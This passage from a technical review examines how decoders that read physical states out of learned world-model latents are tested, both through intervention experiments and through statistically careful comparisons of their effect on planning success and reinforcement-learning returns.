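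| Decoder | Test frames | Squared error | Error of the average picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | From separate episodes | 0.000006 | 0.0019 | 324 |
| PushT | Held-out frames from the stored data | 0.00068 | 0.0048 | 7.1 |
| PushT | 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.0047 | 3.7 |

The Two-Room decoder is almost exact, so an odd picture from it probably comes from the model rather than the decoder. The PushT decoder can locate the block and the agent, but blur in its pictures is not evidence about the model. Its error was nearly twice as high on fresh frames as on held-out frames, probably because the held-out frames had close neighbours in the training data.

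In one Two-Room rollout, the mean squared error between the predicted and real latents was 0.10 for the first block of five actions and at least 1.85 for the later blocks. LeWorldModel's regularizer pushes each latent number towards a variance of 1, so the latents of two unrelated frames would differ by about 2 on this measure. The decoded pictures also show how the prediction went wrong, with the predicted agent stopping at the dividing wall while the real one went through the doorway.

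The cause is less clear. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a smooth predictor lets the agent cross walls when it should not, but here the predicted agent failed to cross where it could. They also note that only the first block was complete and that they padded the rest, which may account for some of the error. In PushT the error grew gradually, from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks, and the predicted T-shaped block stayed close to its true pose.

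The Two-Room episode succeeded despite the bad prediction. The agent finished 15.5 pixels from its goal, just within the tolerance of 16. A person who judged the plan by its decoded pictures would have expected it to fail.

### Plausible values that the latent does not hold

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation World Model*, decode latents that no camera frame produced. Their model has no predictor. It encodes the current and goal pictures, draws a straight line between the two latents, and uses a second network to infer the action that leads from each point on the line to the next. This raises the question of whether the points in between correspond to sensible physical states.

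A small nonlinear probe was trained on latents of real frames, then applied to interpolated latents, which are points on lines between the latents of frames from the same recording. In all four tasks, the probe recovered positions nearly as well from interpolated latents as from encoded ones. It did not cover velocities. Actions were harder to infer from interpolated latents than from encoded ones.

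Yuan and colleagues then used the simulator to render the decoded states as images. The arms and blocks change consistently from frame to frame, but the sharpness of the images doesn't indicate anything about the latent, because a simulator draws an arm at the wrong angle as sharply as one at the right angle. The images should therefore be shown with the readout error.

A decoder trained on images or states can add detail in a similar way, using regularities in its training data. Suppose a scripted controller turns a robot's hand by 1 degree for every centimetre the hand moves to the right, give or take 5 degrees. If the latent stores only the hand's position, a decoder can still estimate the angle with a typical error of only 5 degrees. But if the hand catches on a cube and twists by 40 degrees, the decoded angle will not change.

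Stronger decoders can exploit more complicated regularities. If a hand's angle is uncertain, a decoder that minimises squared error will usually blur the hand, while a generative decoder, which draws one plausible picture, may show it sharply at a typical angle. The blurred picture is less attractive, but it makes the uncertainty easier to see.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) recommends choosing the map from a network's internal values to the quantity of interest from a predefined set of simple functions, which rules out trivial results. This limits what the decoder can compute by itself, but even a linear decoder would learn the link between position and angle in the example above. To remove this link from the data, an experimenter has to record the hand at the same positions with different angles and check whether the decoded angle follows the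 real one.

### Using decoded positions to avoid collisions

A planner can also use the decoded state in its score. Zhu and colleagues tried this in their ball game, where the red ball must reach its target without hitting any white ball. The planner's usual score is the latent distance to the goal, which does little to discourage collisions because two latents can be very similar even when the balls touch in one and narrowly miss in the other.

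They added a penalty based on the decoded positions of the balls:

penalty = Σₜ Σⱼ max(0, 2*r* − *d*ₜⱼ)²

Here *r* is the radius of a ball, and *d*ₜⱼ is the decoded distance between the centres of the red ball and white ball *j* at step *t*. With a radius of 3 pixels, a decoded distance of 7 costs nothing, a distance of 5 costs 1, and a distance of 4 costs 4. The planner uses no true positions. These are the results for models trained on 50,000 episodes:

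| White balls | Penalty | Trials without a collision | Final distance from target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 96.0% | 4.00 | 95.1% |
| 1 | Yes | 99.0% | 4.01 | 97.9% |
| 3 | No | 86.0% | 5.07 | 63.6% |
| 3 | Yes | 92.9% | 5.35 | 66.2% |
| 5 | No | 79.8% | 4.87 | 63.7% |
| 5 | Yes | 90.6% | 5.50 | 65.3% |

With three or five white balls, the penalty roughly halved the number of trials with a collision. It also left the red ball farther from the target, so the success rate rose by only 2 or 3 points. The pattern was similar for models trained on 20,000 episodes.

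A detour around a white ball leaves fewer steps of a short plan for reaching the target, which could explain the larger distance. The decoder may also have contributed, because Zhu and colleagues trained it for this experiment to output positions directly instead of their order-independent training target. It may therefore place identical white balls between their true positions, and the planner would then avoid places where there is no ball.

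When the planner uses the decoder's output, even a detached decoder can change the agent's performance, because its errors carry over into the plan. For example, if the decoded distance is 2 pixels too large, the planner may accept a plan that leads to a collision.

The experiment also shows that an agent may not use everything a decoder can read from its latents. The latents contained the balls' positions accurately enough to prevent about half of the collisions, but the original planner had no term that used those positions to avoid collisions.

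### Testing whether the agent uses a decoded quantity

For most agents, the planner's formula doesn't show which quantities matter. Probes can't show this either, so the experimenter has to intervene on the latent. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues tested a network that predicts legal moves in a board game from the earlier moves. They changed the network's internal representation of the board without changing the list of moves, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

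In the equivalent test for a world model, the experimenter changes the latent so that the decoded position moves by a known amount, then checks whether the rollout, the estimated value and the action change as physics and the task require.

For example, the latent in Model B from the beginning is *u* = *p* + *v* and *w* = *p* − *v*. Suppose the cart is at 0.5 metres and moving at 0.3 metres per second. Adding 0.1 to both *u* and *w* moves the decoded position to 0.6 metres without changing the velocity. Suppose the latent also has a third number, *c*, which is a copy of the position. The predictor recalculates *c* from *u* and *w* at every step, and the policy doesn't use it. A decoder that reads the position from *c* would make no errors on any recording.

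| Edit | Decoded position | Decoded velocity | Action | Next decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 m | 0.3 m/s | −1.3 | 0.53 m |
| Add 0.1 to *u* and *w* | 0.6 m | 0.3 m/s | −1.5 | 0.63 m |
| Add 0.2 to *u* only | 0.6 m | 0.4 m/s | −1.6 | 0.64 m |
| Add 0.1 to *c* only, with the decoder reading *c* | 0.6 m | 0.3 m/s | −1.3 | 0.53 m |

All three edits move the decoded position by 10 centimetres, but only the first gives the response of a real cart at 0.6 metres with an unchanged velocity. Changing *u* alone also alters the velocity. Changing *c* has no effect on the action, and the decoded position returns to 0.53 metres at the next step, so the decoder, though accurate, was reading a number that the agent does not use.

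In a real latent with 192 numbers, countless edits produce the same decoded change. For a linear decoder with matrix *W*, the smallest edit that changes the decoded state by Δ*s* is

Δ*z* = *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹ Δ*s*

This edit may produce a latent unlike any the encoder would output, and the predictor may fail for that reason alone. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the results with the latent, rollout, value and action the model produces when it observes a real cart at 0.6 metres. Random edits of the same size show how much the model responds to any disturbance. If the action doesn't change even for the real cart, perhaps because the agent is already pushing as hard as it can, that situation can't show whether the agent uses position.

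### Changing one velocity and letting the model run

Liu and Chen (2026) ran a careful version of this test, though without an agent, in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their model predicts the motion of two discs colliding in a box. It receives noisy positions and velocities instead of pictures and keeps a recurrent latent of 192 numbers. The edit changes one velocity component of one disc, as if something had nudged it. The model then predicts 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

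They first checked that the model predicts the new motion correctly when it observes the changed velocity, because otherwise they could learn little from a failed edit of the latent. They then compared the latents with and without the velocity change in 1,024 examples and extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. Finally, they fitted a linear formula that gives how far to move the latent along each direction for a requested change in velocity.

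Editing one or two directions was not enough, but four were. Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained copies of the model, with a requirement that at least 80% of the edited rollouts meet all their criteria:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision during the rollout | 86.7% | 100% | 71.1% |
| Collision in the original motion | 91.4% | 92.2% | 97.3% |

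Two of the three copies met the requirement in both situations, which was the standard set in advance. Random edits of the same size did not produce the intended motion in any copy. Edits meant for the other disc or another moment also failed to produce it. These controls are good evidence that the predictor uses the velocity information in those four directions.

The four directions are not a complete physical state, which takes eight numbers for two discs. Liu and Chen found that the effect of an edit spread quickly to the rest of the latent. The same directions could also change both velocity components of a disc at once, although the fitting used only single changes. About 90% of these combined edits met the criteria.

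Liu and Chen edited a disc's position by moving one coordinate 0.05 to 0.2 units, but these edits failed the controls that distinguish a targeted edit from a general disturbance. A test that measured only whether the rollout improved at all could have missed this failure.

The training data included trajectories with altered velocities, which may have made velocity easier to edit. Because all actions were zero and there was no policy or value estimate, the result concerns what the predictor uses and doesn't show what an agent would do.

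### The pendulum study

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested interventions on TD-MPC2, a model that controls an agent. They trained 35 models to swing up a pendulum, five in each of seven conditions. One condition was a baseline, and the other six made the training rollouts shorter or longer, the latent smaller or larger, or the data augmentation weaker or stronger.

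The models received 32 numbers rather than pictures. A fixed random network computed these numbers from the pendulum's three measurements. An affine map converted latents back into the 32 numbers, so the study does not decode an angle in degrees or a velocity in radians per second.

Before editing anything, Francisco and colleagues compared decoded rollouts with the true motion. They also scored several simple alternatives, including a "memorizer" that looks up the most similar recorded observation. The trained models did significantly better than the best alternative in two of the seven conditions at 5 steps, six at 10 steps, and none at 25 steps. The score compares the shapes of the two trajectories and tolerates differences in timing, so a model that predicts the right swing at the wrong speed can still score well.

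For the interventions, they found the directions in the latent that respond most to changes in the observation. They edited the latent along these directions, ran the model forward, and compared the change in the decoded rollout with the change in a simulated pendulum:

relative error = ‖model's change − simulator's change‖ / ‖simulator's change‖

A perfect response scores 0, and failing to respond scores 1. A response in the right direction but twice the correct size also scores 1. A response of the correct size scores 1.41 if it is at a right angle to the correct direction, and 2 if it is exactly opposite.

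| Steps after the edit | Baseline | Lowest of the seven conditions | Highest of the seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| 25 | 2.09 | 1.73 | 2.27 |

In every condition, the models' response to an edit was less accurate after 10 steps than a prediction of no change. The condition without data augmentation had the lowest error at all three horizons, yet it was the only one that did not significantly beat the alternatives at 10 steps in the ordinary rollout test. So matching the recorded motion and responding correctly to an edit appear to be different abilities.

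The results do not show that TD-MPC2 fails to use the pendulum's state. Francisco and colleagues tested states in which the pendulum spins faster than random actions normally make it spin, so the errors may reflect poor extrapolation. The affine map could also decode the edited latents incorrectly, or the chosen directions could omit some of the relevant information. The intervention protocol has no equivalent of Liu and Chen's first check, in which the model observes the changed state directly. That check would help distinguish a bad edit from a bad predictor.

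The study also measured only rollouts, not whether the value or the action changed. It suggests that TD-MPC2's lack of an observation decoder may be responsible, but it did not test DreamerV3, which has one.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two world models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. Probes recovered the ball's position with an R squared of up to 0.85 in Breakout and at least 0.95 in Pong. Liu and Chen also report that shifting the latents in directions taken from the probes changed the models' predictions. The pendulum results show why such changes must also match the physics.

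### Information spread over many directions

An edit can fail because the latent stores the same quantity in several places. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied how large video networks encode a ball's direction of motion. They fitted a linear probe, removed the latent-space direction the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until they did no better than chance. This took 40 to 50 rounds in the layers where the direction of motion first becomes readable, about a third of the way through the network.

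Editing only one of these probe directions left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the intended angle, while editing all of them together brought the error below half a degree. A linear decoder that uses only a few directions may therefore read a quantity well but be a poor tool for changing it, because the rest of the latent still encodes the old value. The error was measured on the decoded angle, so the result shows how widely the information is spread but not whether the network's predictions depend on it.

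Joseph and colleagues also removed part of the network's computation instead of editing its latents. Transformers use attention to combine information from different patches of a video. In the same layers, they suppressed attention between patches that are close together in space, in time or in both. They then measured how well probes could decode the direction of motion, distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, and classify ordinary photographs:

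| Attention suppressed | Direction of motion, R² | Possible or impossible | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Close in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Close in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Close in both, smaller range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Photograph classification changed little, so the damage mostly affected motion processing. Joseph and colleagues conclude that both motion tasks depend on this local attention, but the two did not decline together. Suppressing attention across time reduced the possible-or-impossible judgement almost to chance (50%), while the direction of motion was still easy to decode. In the last row, the direction was almost lost but the judgement was still above chance.

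This suggests that the judgement does not simply rely on the direction that a decoder reads. The geometric analysis supports this, since the parts of the latent used for the two tasks overlap no more than random parts would. But the judgement also came from a probe, and these networks do not choose actions.

An agent's behavior is the clearest outcome to measure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It looks for internal representations of concepts relevant to planning, then intervenes on them in levels that contain a shortcut for the player or for a box. An experimenter can see the effect of an intervention in the agent's route, without trusting a decoder. The agent has no separate world model, but the same kind of test would work for one that does.

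### Whether decoders help people

An accurate decoder may not help people understand an agent. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare people who see decoded states with people who don't. Maes and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues did not run this comparison and interpreted their decoded pictures themselves. Their evidence for interpretability consists of low readout errors and examples they found informative.

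LePlanner's development shows how debugging can work without decoded states. An early version succeeded in 88% of PushT trials when it carried out its whole five-block plan, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block. More frequent replanning should normally help. Bansal and colleagues ruled out six possible causes of the drop, including inaccurate predictions by the world model.

They found the fault by plotting a single number per block, the predicted latent distance to the goal. The distance was smallest at the fifth block even when the goal was only one block away. The training loss rewarded arrival only at the end of the plan, so each new plan postponed arrival again. After they changed the loss to reward arrival at the right time, the success rate with frequent replanning rose to 94%. A decoded plan might also have exposed the fault, by showing the agent taking five blocks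 for a one-block trip.

A user study could deliberately insert faults of this kind into agents. One group would see the camera images and actions, and another would also see the decoded rollouts. Both groups would predict whether each trial succeeds and identify the fault, and the experimenters would compare their accuracy and speed. A third group should see output from a decoder that produces plausible but wrong values for one quantity. If this group were as confident as the second, the display would be encouraging unwarranted trust in the decoder.

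## Designing a comparison that isolates the decoder's cost

A coupled decoder may lower the agent's return or success rate. To measure this effect, the experimenter has to train the same world model several times and change only the decoder. Comparing two different agents, one with a decoder and one without, can't isolate the effect because the agents will differ in many other ways.

### Three versions of the same training

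The experiment needs three versions of the training: one with no decoder, one with a detached decoder, and one with a coupled decoder. The experimenter repeats the coupled version at several weights λ, for example 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 with standardised targets. All versions get the same data, number of updates and amount of tuning.

| Comparison | What a difference means |
|---|---|
| Detached against none | A fault in the code, or chance |
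| Coupled against detached | The decoding loss changed the world model |
| Coupled against none | The full effect of adding the decoder, including any fault |
| Coupled at different weights | The effect depends on how strongly the decoder shapes training |

With the same starting weights and data order, the detached arm should produce exactly the same world model as the arm without a decoder. A shared limit on gradient size can break this match, as noted earlier. A shared random number generator can too, because creating the decoder uses random numbers, so the world model may start from different weights even with the same seed. Giving the decoder its own generator fixes this. Some GPU computations also vary slightly from run to run, and then the two arms can match only on average. The quickest check is to compare the two world models' weights after a few hundred updates, before small rounding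 differences have grown.

Both arms of the comparison need the same number of updates, because extra training can look like a benefit of the decoder. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained released copies of LeWorldModel for five more epochs, one arm with a coupled decoder for the physical state and one without. In Two-Room, the next-state error, read with a separate frozen decoder, fell by 91.8% with the coupled decoder and by 93.1% without it. Planning success did not separate the two arms either. Without the second arm, the improvement from longer training would have looked like an effect of the coupled decoder.

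Giving every arm the same data is harder when the agent collects its own. A coupled decoder changes the policy and therefore the states the agent visits, so arms trained for the same number of steps can still see different data. Training every arm on one fixed set of recordings removes this difference and shows how much of the effect remains.

The results should also include the added parameters and training time. For cube stacking, Hara and Suzuki's linear decoders add at most 1,737 parameters to a model of about 16 million, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain any change in success. A large decoder, however, can slow training even if it is detached. If it makes each update take 20% longer, an experimenter with a fixed time budget can run only 83% as many updates.

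### Returns over many training runs

Two runs of the same training program can end with quite different returns because the starting weights, data order and agent's exploration all vary. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured this variation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) by running each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. With the few runs that most papers report, comparing median scores could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order. The researchers estimated that a reliable comparison of medians needs 50 to 100 runs, and few groups can do that many.

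For 3 to 10 runs, the recommended interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each task, and recomputes the average score. The interval is the middle 95% of the averages from thousands of repetitions. It tends to be too narrow with only three runs. A decoder comparison needs the interval for the difference between two arms, because the arms' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

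Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme runs can't dominate. This average would hide the harm from a decoder that ruins one run in ten but leaves most unchanged, so the comparison should also plot every run. It should score all arms at the same point in training. In the Atari study, reporting the best score reached during training instead of the final one changed the results by more than the differences between algorithms.

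To show that the decoder does not meaningfully reduce the return, the experimenter has to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2% of the return, and the interval for the difference in return has to exclude any larger loss. An interval that includes zero does not show this by itself.

### Success on identical trials

An agent that plans towards a goal either succeeds or fails on each trial, and every arm can attempt the same trials. McNemar's test uses only the trials on which two arms disagree. If *b* trials succeed only without the decoder and *c* only with it, the statistic is

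(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the arms are equally good, this exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here is an invented example with 1,000 shared trials:

| | Success with decoder | Failure with decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Success without decoder | 425 | 90 |
| Failure without decoder | 60 | 425 |

The success rate is 51.5% without the decoder and 48.5% with it, a difference of 3 points. McNemar's statistic is 30²/150, or 6.0, which gives *p* ≈ 0.014. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.6 to 5.4 points.

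Treating the arms as two independent samples would lead to a different conclusion. At about 50% success, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000), or 2.2 points, so a difference of 3 points would be only 1.34 standard errors (*p* ≈ 0.18). Pairing reduces the standard error because some trials are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and that variation cancels when the two models face the same trials.

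*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against the exact and continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test because both miss too many real differences. With 150 disagreements, the choice of version matters little, since the continuity correction raises *p* only to 0.018.

The planner also adds randomness, because the cross-entropy method samples plans at random. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a fixed model's success rates had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 4.7 points across five planner seeds. With 50 trials per evaluation, Cheung and He found a much wider spread on OGBench-Cube, where the same unmodified model scored from 58% to 84% across three seeds.

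*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attempting each of 300 start-and-goal pairs with three planner seeds. It averages each method's three outcomes for each pair, subtracts one method's average from the other's, and bootstraps the differences. The bootstrap replaces McNemar's test, which needs a single outcome per trial.

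### What pairing cannot fix

The *p* of 0.014 in the example applies only to those two trained models. Retraining both from new random weights could reverse the result. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, points out that McNemar's test does not measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness in the learning algorithm, so it is suitable for comparing training methods only if that variation is small. Measuring the variation requires training the models repeatedly.

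With coupled decoders, the measured effect on task performance can vary widely between seeds. Hara and Suzuki trained five cube-stacking models with decoders for every quantity in the success criterion, using different weights and seeds. The gains ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points on the same 2,000 trials. The weights can't explain most of that spread, because three seeds at a single setting gained 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 points. The mean of these three gains is 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −7.5 to 18.5 if we treat them as independent draws from a normal distribution.

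All five gains are positive, which is stronger evidence of a benefit than that interval suggests. But the arm without a decoder also needs repeated runs. If several decoder runs are compared with the same baseline run, and that run happens to be poor, all their gains will be too high.

Running more trials per model doesn't reduce the uncertainty from variation between training runs. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a true drop of 3 points due to the decoder with 80% probability would take about 28 runs per arm. Ten runs per arm would be enough to detect a drop of about 5 points.

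A practical design trains each method with several seeds and tests all methods on the same trials. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) uses ten training seeds, and for each seed all methods plan on the same 100 test instances. In a decoder experiment, each seed would give one difference between the coupled and detached arms, and the confidence interval would be calculated from those ten differences.

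### Splitting the results

An overall success rate can average out opposite effects. In Hara and Suzuki's cube-stacking experiments, a coupled decoder that predicted only the hand's position lowered the overall success rate by 1.3 points, which was not significant. Success rose by 5.9 points on trials where only the hand had to move and fell by 8.2 points on trials where a cube also had to move.

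A split like this has to depend only on the start and goal, because sorting trials by what a model did would favour one side of the comparison. Physical distance to the goal is another useful basis. You et al. prefer it to the number of recorded steps because a robot arm can move far or hardly at all in the same number of steps. Cheung and He group PushT trials by how much training data covers the block's starting position. Their original model succeeded in 80% of trials in the sparsest areas and 100% in the densest, so a benefit could appear only in the sparser areas.

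A task that is too hard is equally uninformative. When Hara and Suzuki tightened the hand's tolerance from 2 centimetres to 1, their baseline succeeded in 0.7% of stacking trials, so adding a decoder could hardly lower the success rate.

The comparison should report probe error beside each success rate, using fresh probes on every arm. If the coupled decoder did not make its targets easier to read, as with Reacher's unwrapped joint angles, an unchanged success rate gives little evidence of how better decoding would affect success. If readout improved but success did not, the missing precision probably did not cause the failures. If success fell while the targets became easier to read, the probes for other quantities may show what information the latent lost.

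### Labels, weights and scales

A coupled decoder adds both an extra loss and the information in its labels. The encoder may learn something from a simulator's exact positions that it did not learn from the pictures and actions alone, and that benefit can mask damage from competition between the losses. The detached arm does not separate these two effects, because its labels never reach the world model. It can help to add an arm whose coupled decoder predicts quantities the model already receives as inputs, such as the robot's own joint angles. These labels add no new information, although the loss still makes those quantities more important to the latent.

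Tuning can also create an apparent benefit. Suppose the decoder has no effect at any of five weights, and each measured success rate has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the five will exceed the true rate by about 4.7 points on average. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the weight on one set of seeds and trials and reporting results on another. The baseline should also get the same number of tuning attempts, for example at different learning rates.

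Hara and Suzuki tried several weights only for the hand in cube stacking, and compared them on the same 2,000 trials they used for evaluation. Their main table shows the hand-only model at λ = 1, which did worse than at 0.03, so they did not just report the best weight. Results from a single evaluation seed can also be misleading. The new model in *VIScore* (2026) did very well on one seed, but with three fresh seeds its success rate was similar to LeWorldModel's.

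Weights are comparable only if the targets have the same scale, as the earlier two-quantity example showed. Even with standardised targets, λ is not comparable between different world models, because the models' own losses also differ in size. A fairer measure of the decoder's strength is the size of its gradient at the encoder relative to that of the gradient from the model's own loss.

### When the planner limits success

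A planner can fail even with a good world model, and those failures may hide the decoder's effect. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested for such failures in DINO-WM and two similar models. These models process actions in blocks of five. The usual planner draws all five independently at random, so they partly cancel out and the search rarely tries a strong push in one direction. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times, keeping the model, score and number of rollouts the same.

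Replacing the original search with a new one reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials, so the original search caused at least 55% of the failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. On Wall, a navigation task, the new search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing DINO-WM's predictor with a newer one removed only two.

The planner's share of the failures depends on the task. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) took failed trials with a known solution and computed the planner's score for that solution. If the solution scored better than every plan the search had tried, the search had missed it. This happened in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures on PushT, but in none of the 67 on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. In the Metaworld failures, the model's predictions made a failing plan look at least as good as the known solution.

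The formula for scoring plans can also limit performance. You et al. gave LeWorldModel's planner four times as many candidate plans, and success on the most distant goals rose by at most 3.2 points in any of four tasks. They then replaced the straight-line distance between latents with the shortest path through a network of neighbouring recorded latents. Success on the most distant Two-Room goals rose from 27% to 95% without changes to the encoder or predictor.

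If the planner's search misses good plans in every arm, a coupled decoder could damage or improve the latent without changing the success rate much. A coupled decoder can also stretch the latent along the quantities it decodes, which changes the distances the planner compares. Any measured drop in the success rate therefore depends on both the model and the planner. Running every arm with a second planner, and scoring known solutions on the failed trials, shows whether the drop persists when the search improves.

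## Effect on reinforcement-learning returns

In published experiments, coupled state decoders have raised returns on some tasks and lowered them on others. Returns improved most clearly on tasks where the agent must remember something its current observation does not show. They fell most consistently when a state decoder replaced the image decoder of an agent that learns from camera images.

Many more experiments concern decoders that reconstruct the observation. Their results apply only partly to state decoders, because an image contains thousands of numbers, many of them irrelevant to the task, while a physical state contains perhaps ten or twenty. State labels can also give the encoder information that is missing from the observation.

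### A state decoder without a world model

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, tested a coupled state decoder in an agent without a predictor. The agent uses soft actor-critic, which learns a policy and a critic directly from experience. Its encoder compresses three successive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 50 numbers.

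The same method did far better when it received the true state instead of pictures. On ball-in-cup catch, in which the agent swings a cup to catch a ball attached to it, the return was 981 from the state and 593 from pictures. On a walking task, it was 974 from the state and 33 from pictures. Teaching the encoder to represent the state therefore seemed a promising way to close the gap.

The decoder was a three-layer network with 1,024 hidden units. Its loss was half the squared error between the decoded state and the simulator's state, and its gradients also updated the encoder. Yarats and colleagues report that adding the decoder helped less than they expected. On ball-in-cup catch, the agent's learning curve fell below that of the same agent without a decoder.

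They suggest that so few targets provide too weak a signal to train a large image encoder. The state in ball-in-cup catch has 8 numbers, while the three frames together have 63,504. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of targets or the weight on the decoding loss. That loss also compares the state in its original units, so a quantity with a large range could have dominated the loss.

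Yarats and colleagues then replaced the state decoder with an image decoder, which needs no state labels, and the agent matched PlaNet and other leading methods. Reconstructing images improved the return and also made the state easier to decode. On a cheetah-running task, linear probes predicted positions and velocities much more accurately from this agent's latent than from that of an agent without a decoder.

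The first version used a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the latent, and training it together with the policy was unstable. Removing the noise and blocking the policy's gradients from the encoder made training stable. Adding a decoder can therefore lower return because of such details rather than because of what the decoder reconstructs.

### Decoding hidden state in Dreamer

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, tested state decoders in a world model on 62 tasks. A POMDP is a control problem in which the agent observes only part of the state. Their Informed Dreamer is DreamerV3 with a decoder that predicts privileged information (available only during training) instead of reconstructing the observation. The encoder still receives only the observation, so the trained agent can act without the privileged information.

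A memory of past observations and actions is provably sufficient for optimal control if it can be updated step by step and predicts the reward and the next privileged information as accurately as the full history does. The proof assumes that the observation reveals nothing about the state beyond what the privileged information contains. It does not guarantee that training will find such a memory, or find it faster.

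The experiments used DreamerV3's original settings and five training runs per task:

| Tasks | What the agent observes | What the decoder predicts | Tasks with a higher final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Hike | Noisy position or altitude | Exact position and orientation | 3 of 4 |
| Velocity Control | Joint velocities | Joint positions and velocities | 13 of 18 |
| Pop Gym | Partial or noisy readings, including memory games | Full state | 7 of 10 |
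| Flickering Atari | Game screen, blank half the time | Relevant variables from the game's memory | 6 of 12 |
| Flickering Control | Camera image, blank half the time | Full state | 2 of 18 |

In Velocity Control, the average return over the 18 tasks rose from 328 to 347 (6%). In Flickering Control, it fell from 377 to 350 (7%). If the decoder made no difference and the return on each task were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as Velocity Control's 13 to 5 would occur about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Flickering Control's 16 to 2 about 0.1% of the time. The evidence for harm in Flickering Control is therefore stronger than the evidence for a benefit in Velocity Control.

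Results on single tasks are often too noisy to interpret. On Walker Run in Velocity Control, for example, the return rose by 34 points, but the standard error of that difference is 44. These are some of the larger changes, with standard deviations over the five runs:

| Task | DreamerV3 | Informed Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin, velocities only | 187 ± 39 | 246 ± 62 |
| Reacher Hard, velocities only | 392 ± 149 | 466 ± 26 |
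| Pendulum Swingup, velocities only | 301 ± 40 | 234 ± 200 |
| Repeat Previous, 4 steps | −0.01 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.13 |
| Repeat Previous, 64 steps | −0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Concentration | 0.01 ± 0.16 | −0.24 ± 0.09 |
| Asteroids, flickering | 362 ± 113 | 581 ± 96 |
| Hero, flickering | 2,865 ± 1,055 | 2,034 ± 227 |
| Cheetah Run, flickering images | 373 ± 31 | 297 ± 23 |
| Hopper Stand, flickering images | 420 ± 57 | 331 ± 28 |

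The strongest evidence for a state decoder comes from Repeat Previous, a task in which the agent sees a random symbol at each step and earns reward by naming the one it saw a fixed number of steps earlier. The full state includes all the symbols the agent has to remember, so the decoding loss trains its memory to keep them. With a delay of 32 or 64 steps, ordinary DreamerV3 did not improve during training, while Informed Dreamer learned the task.

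### What the Dreamer comparisons isolate

The two control suites test different changes. In Velocity Control, ordinary DreamerV3 already decodes the joint velocities, and Informed Dreamer also decodes the positions. Adding a detached position decoder to ordinary DreamerV3 would not change the agent, so the ordinary DreamerV3 runs can serve as the detached version. Velocity Control is therefore the closest available comparison of coupled and detached state decoders in Dreamer, but it does not separate the effect of the extra loss from the effect of the information in the position labels.

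In Flickering Control, Informed Dreamer replaces the image decoder with a state decoder. The lower returns could come from removing the image decoder or from adding the state decoder. Testing a version with both decoders would separate these effects, but Lambrechts and colleagues did not train one.

The loss of the picture decoder is a likely cause, given an ablation by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues in the DreamerV3 paper. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from changing the latent. Stopping the reconstruction gradients hurt performance more. The results on ball-in-cup catch also fit this explanation. Informed Dreamer's return was almost the same as DreamerV3's with velocity input (468 and 465), but lower with flickering images (456 and 479).

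However, the Flickering Atari experiments also replaced a picture decoder with a state decoder, and the return rose in half of the games, so losing the picture decoder is not always harmful. Lambrechts and colleagues chose their Atari targets more selectively, keeping only the variables that matter in each game.

### Hidden quantities and two encoders

*Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why Informed Dreamer can fail. Informed Dreamer's encoder receives only the observation, but its decoder must predict information that the observation may not contain.

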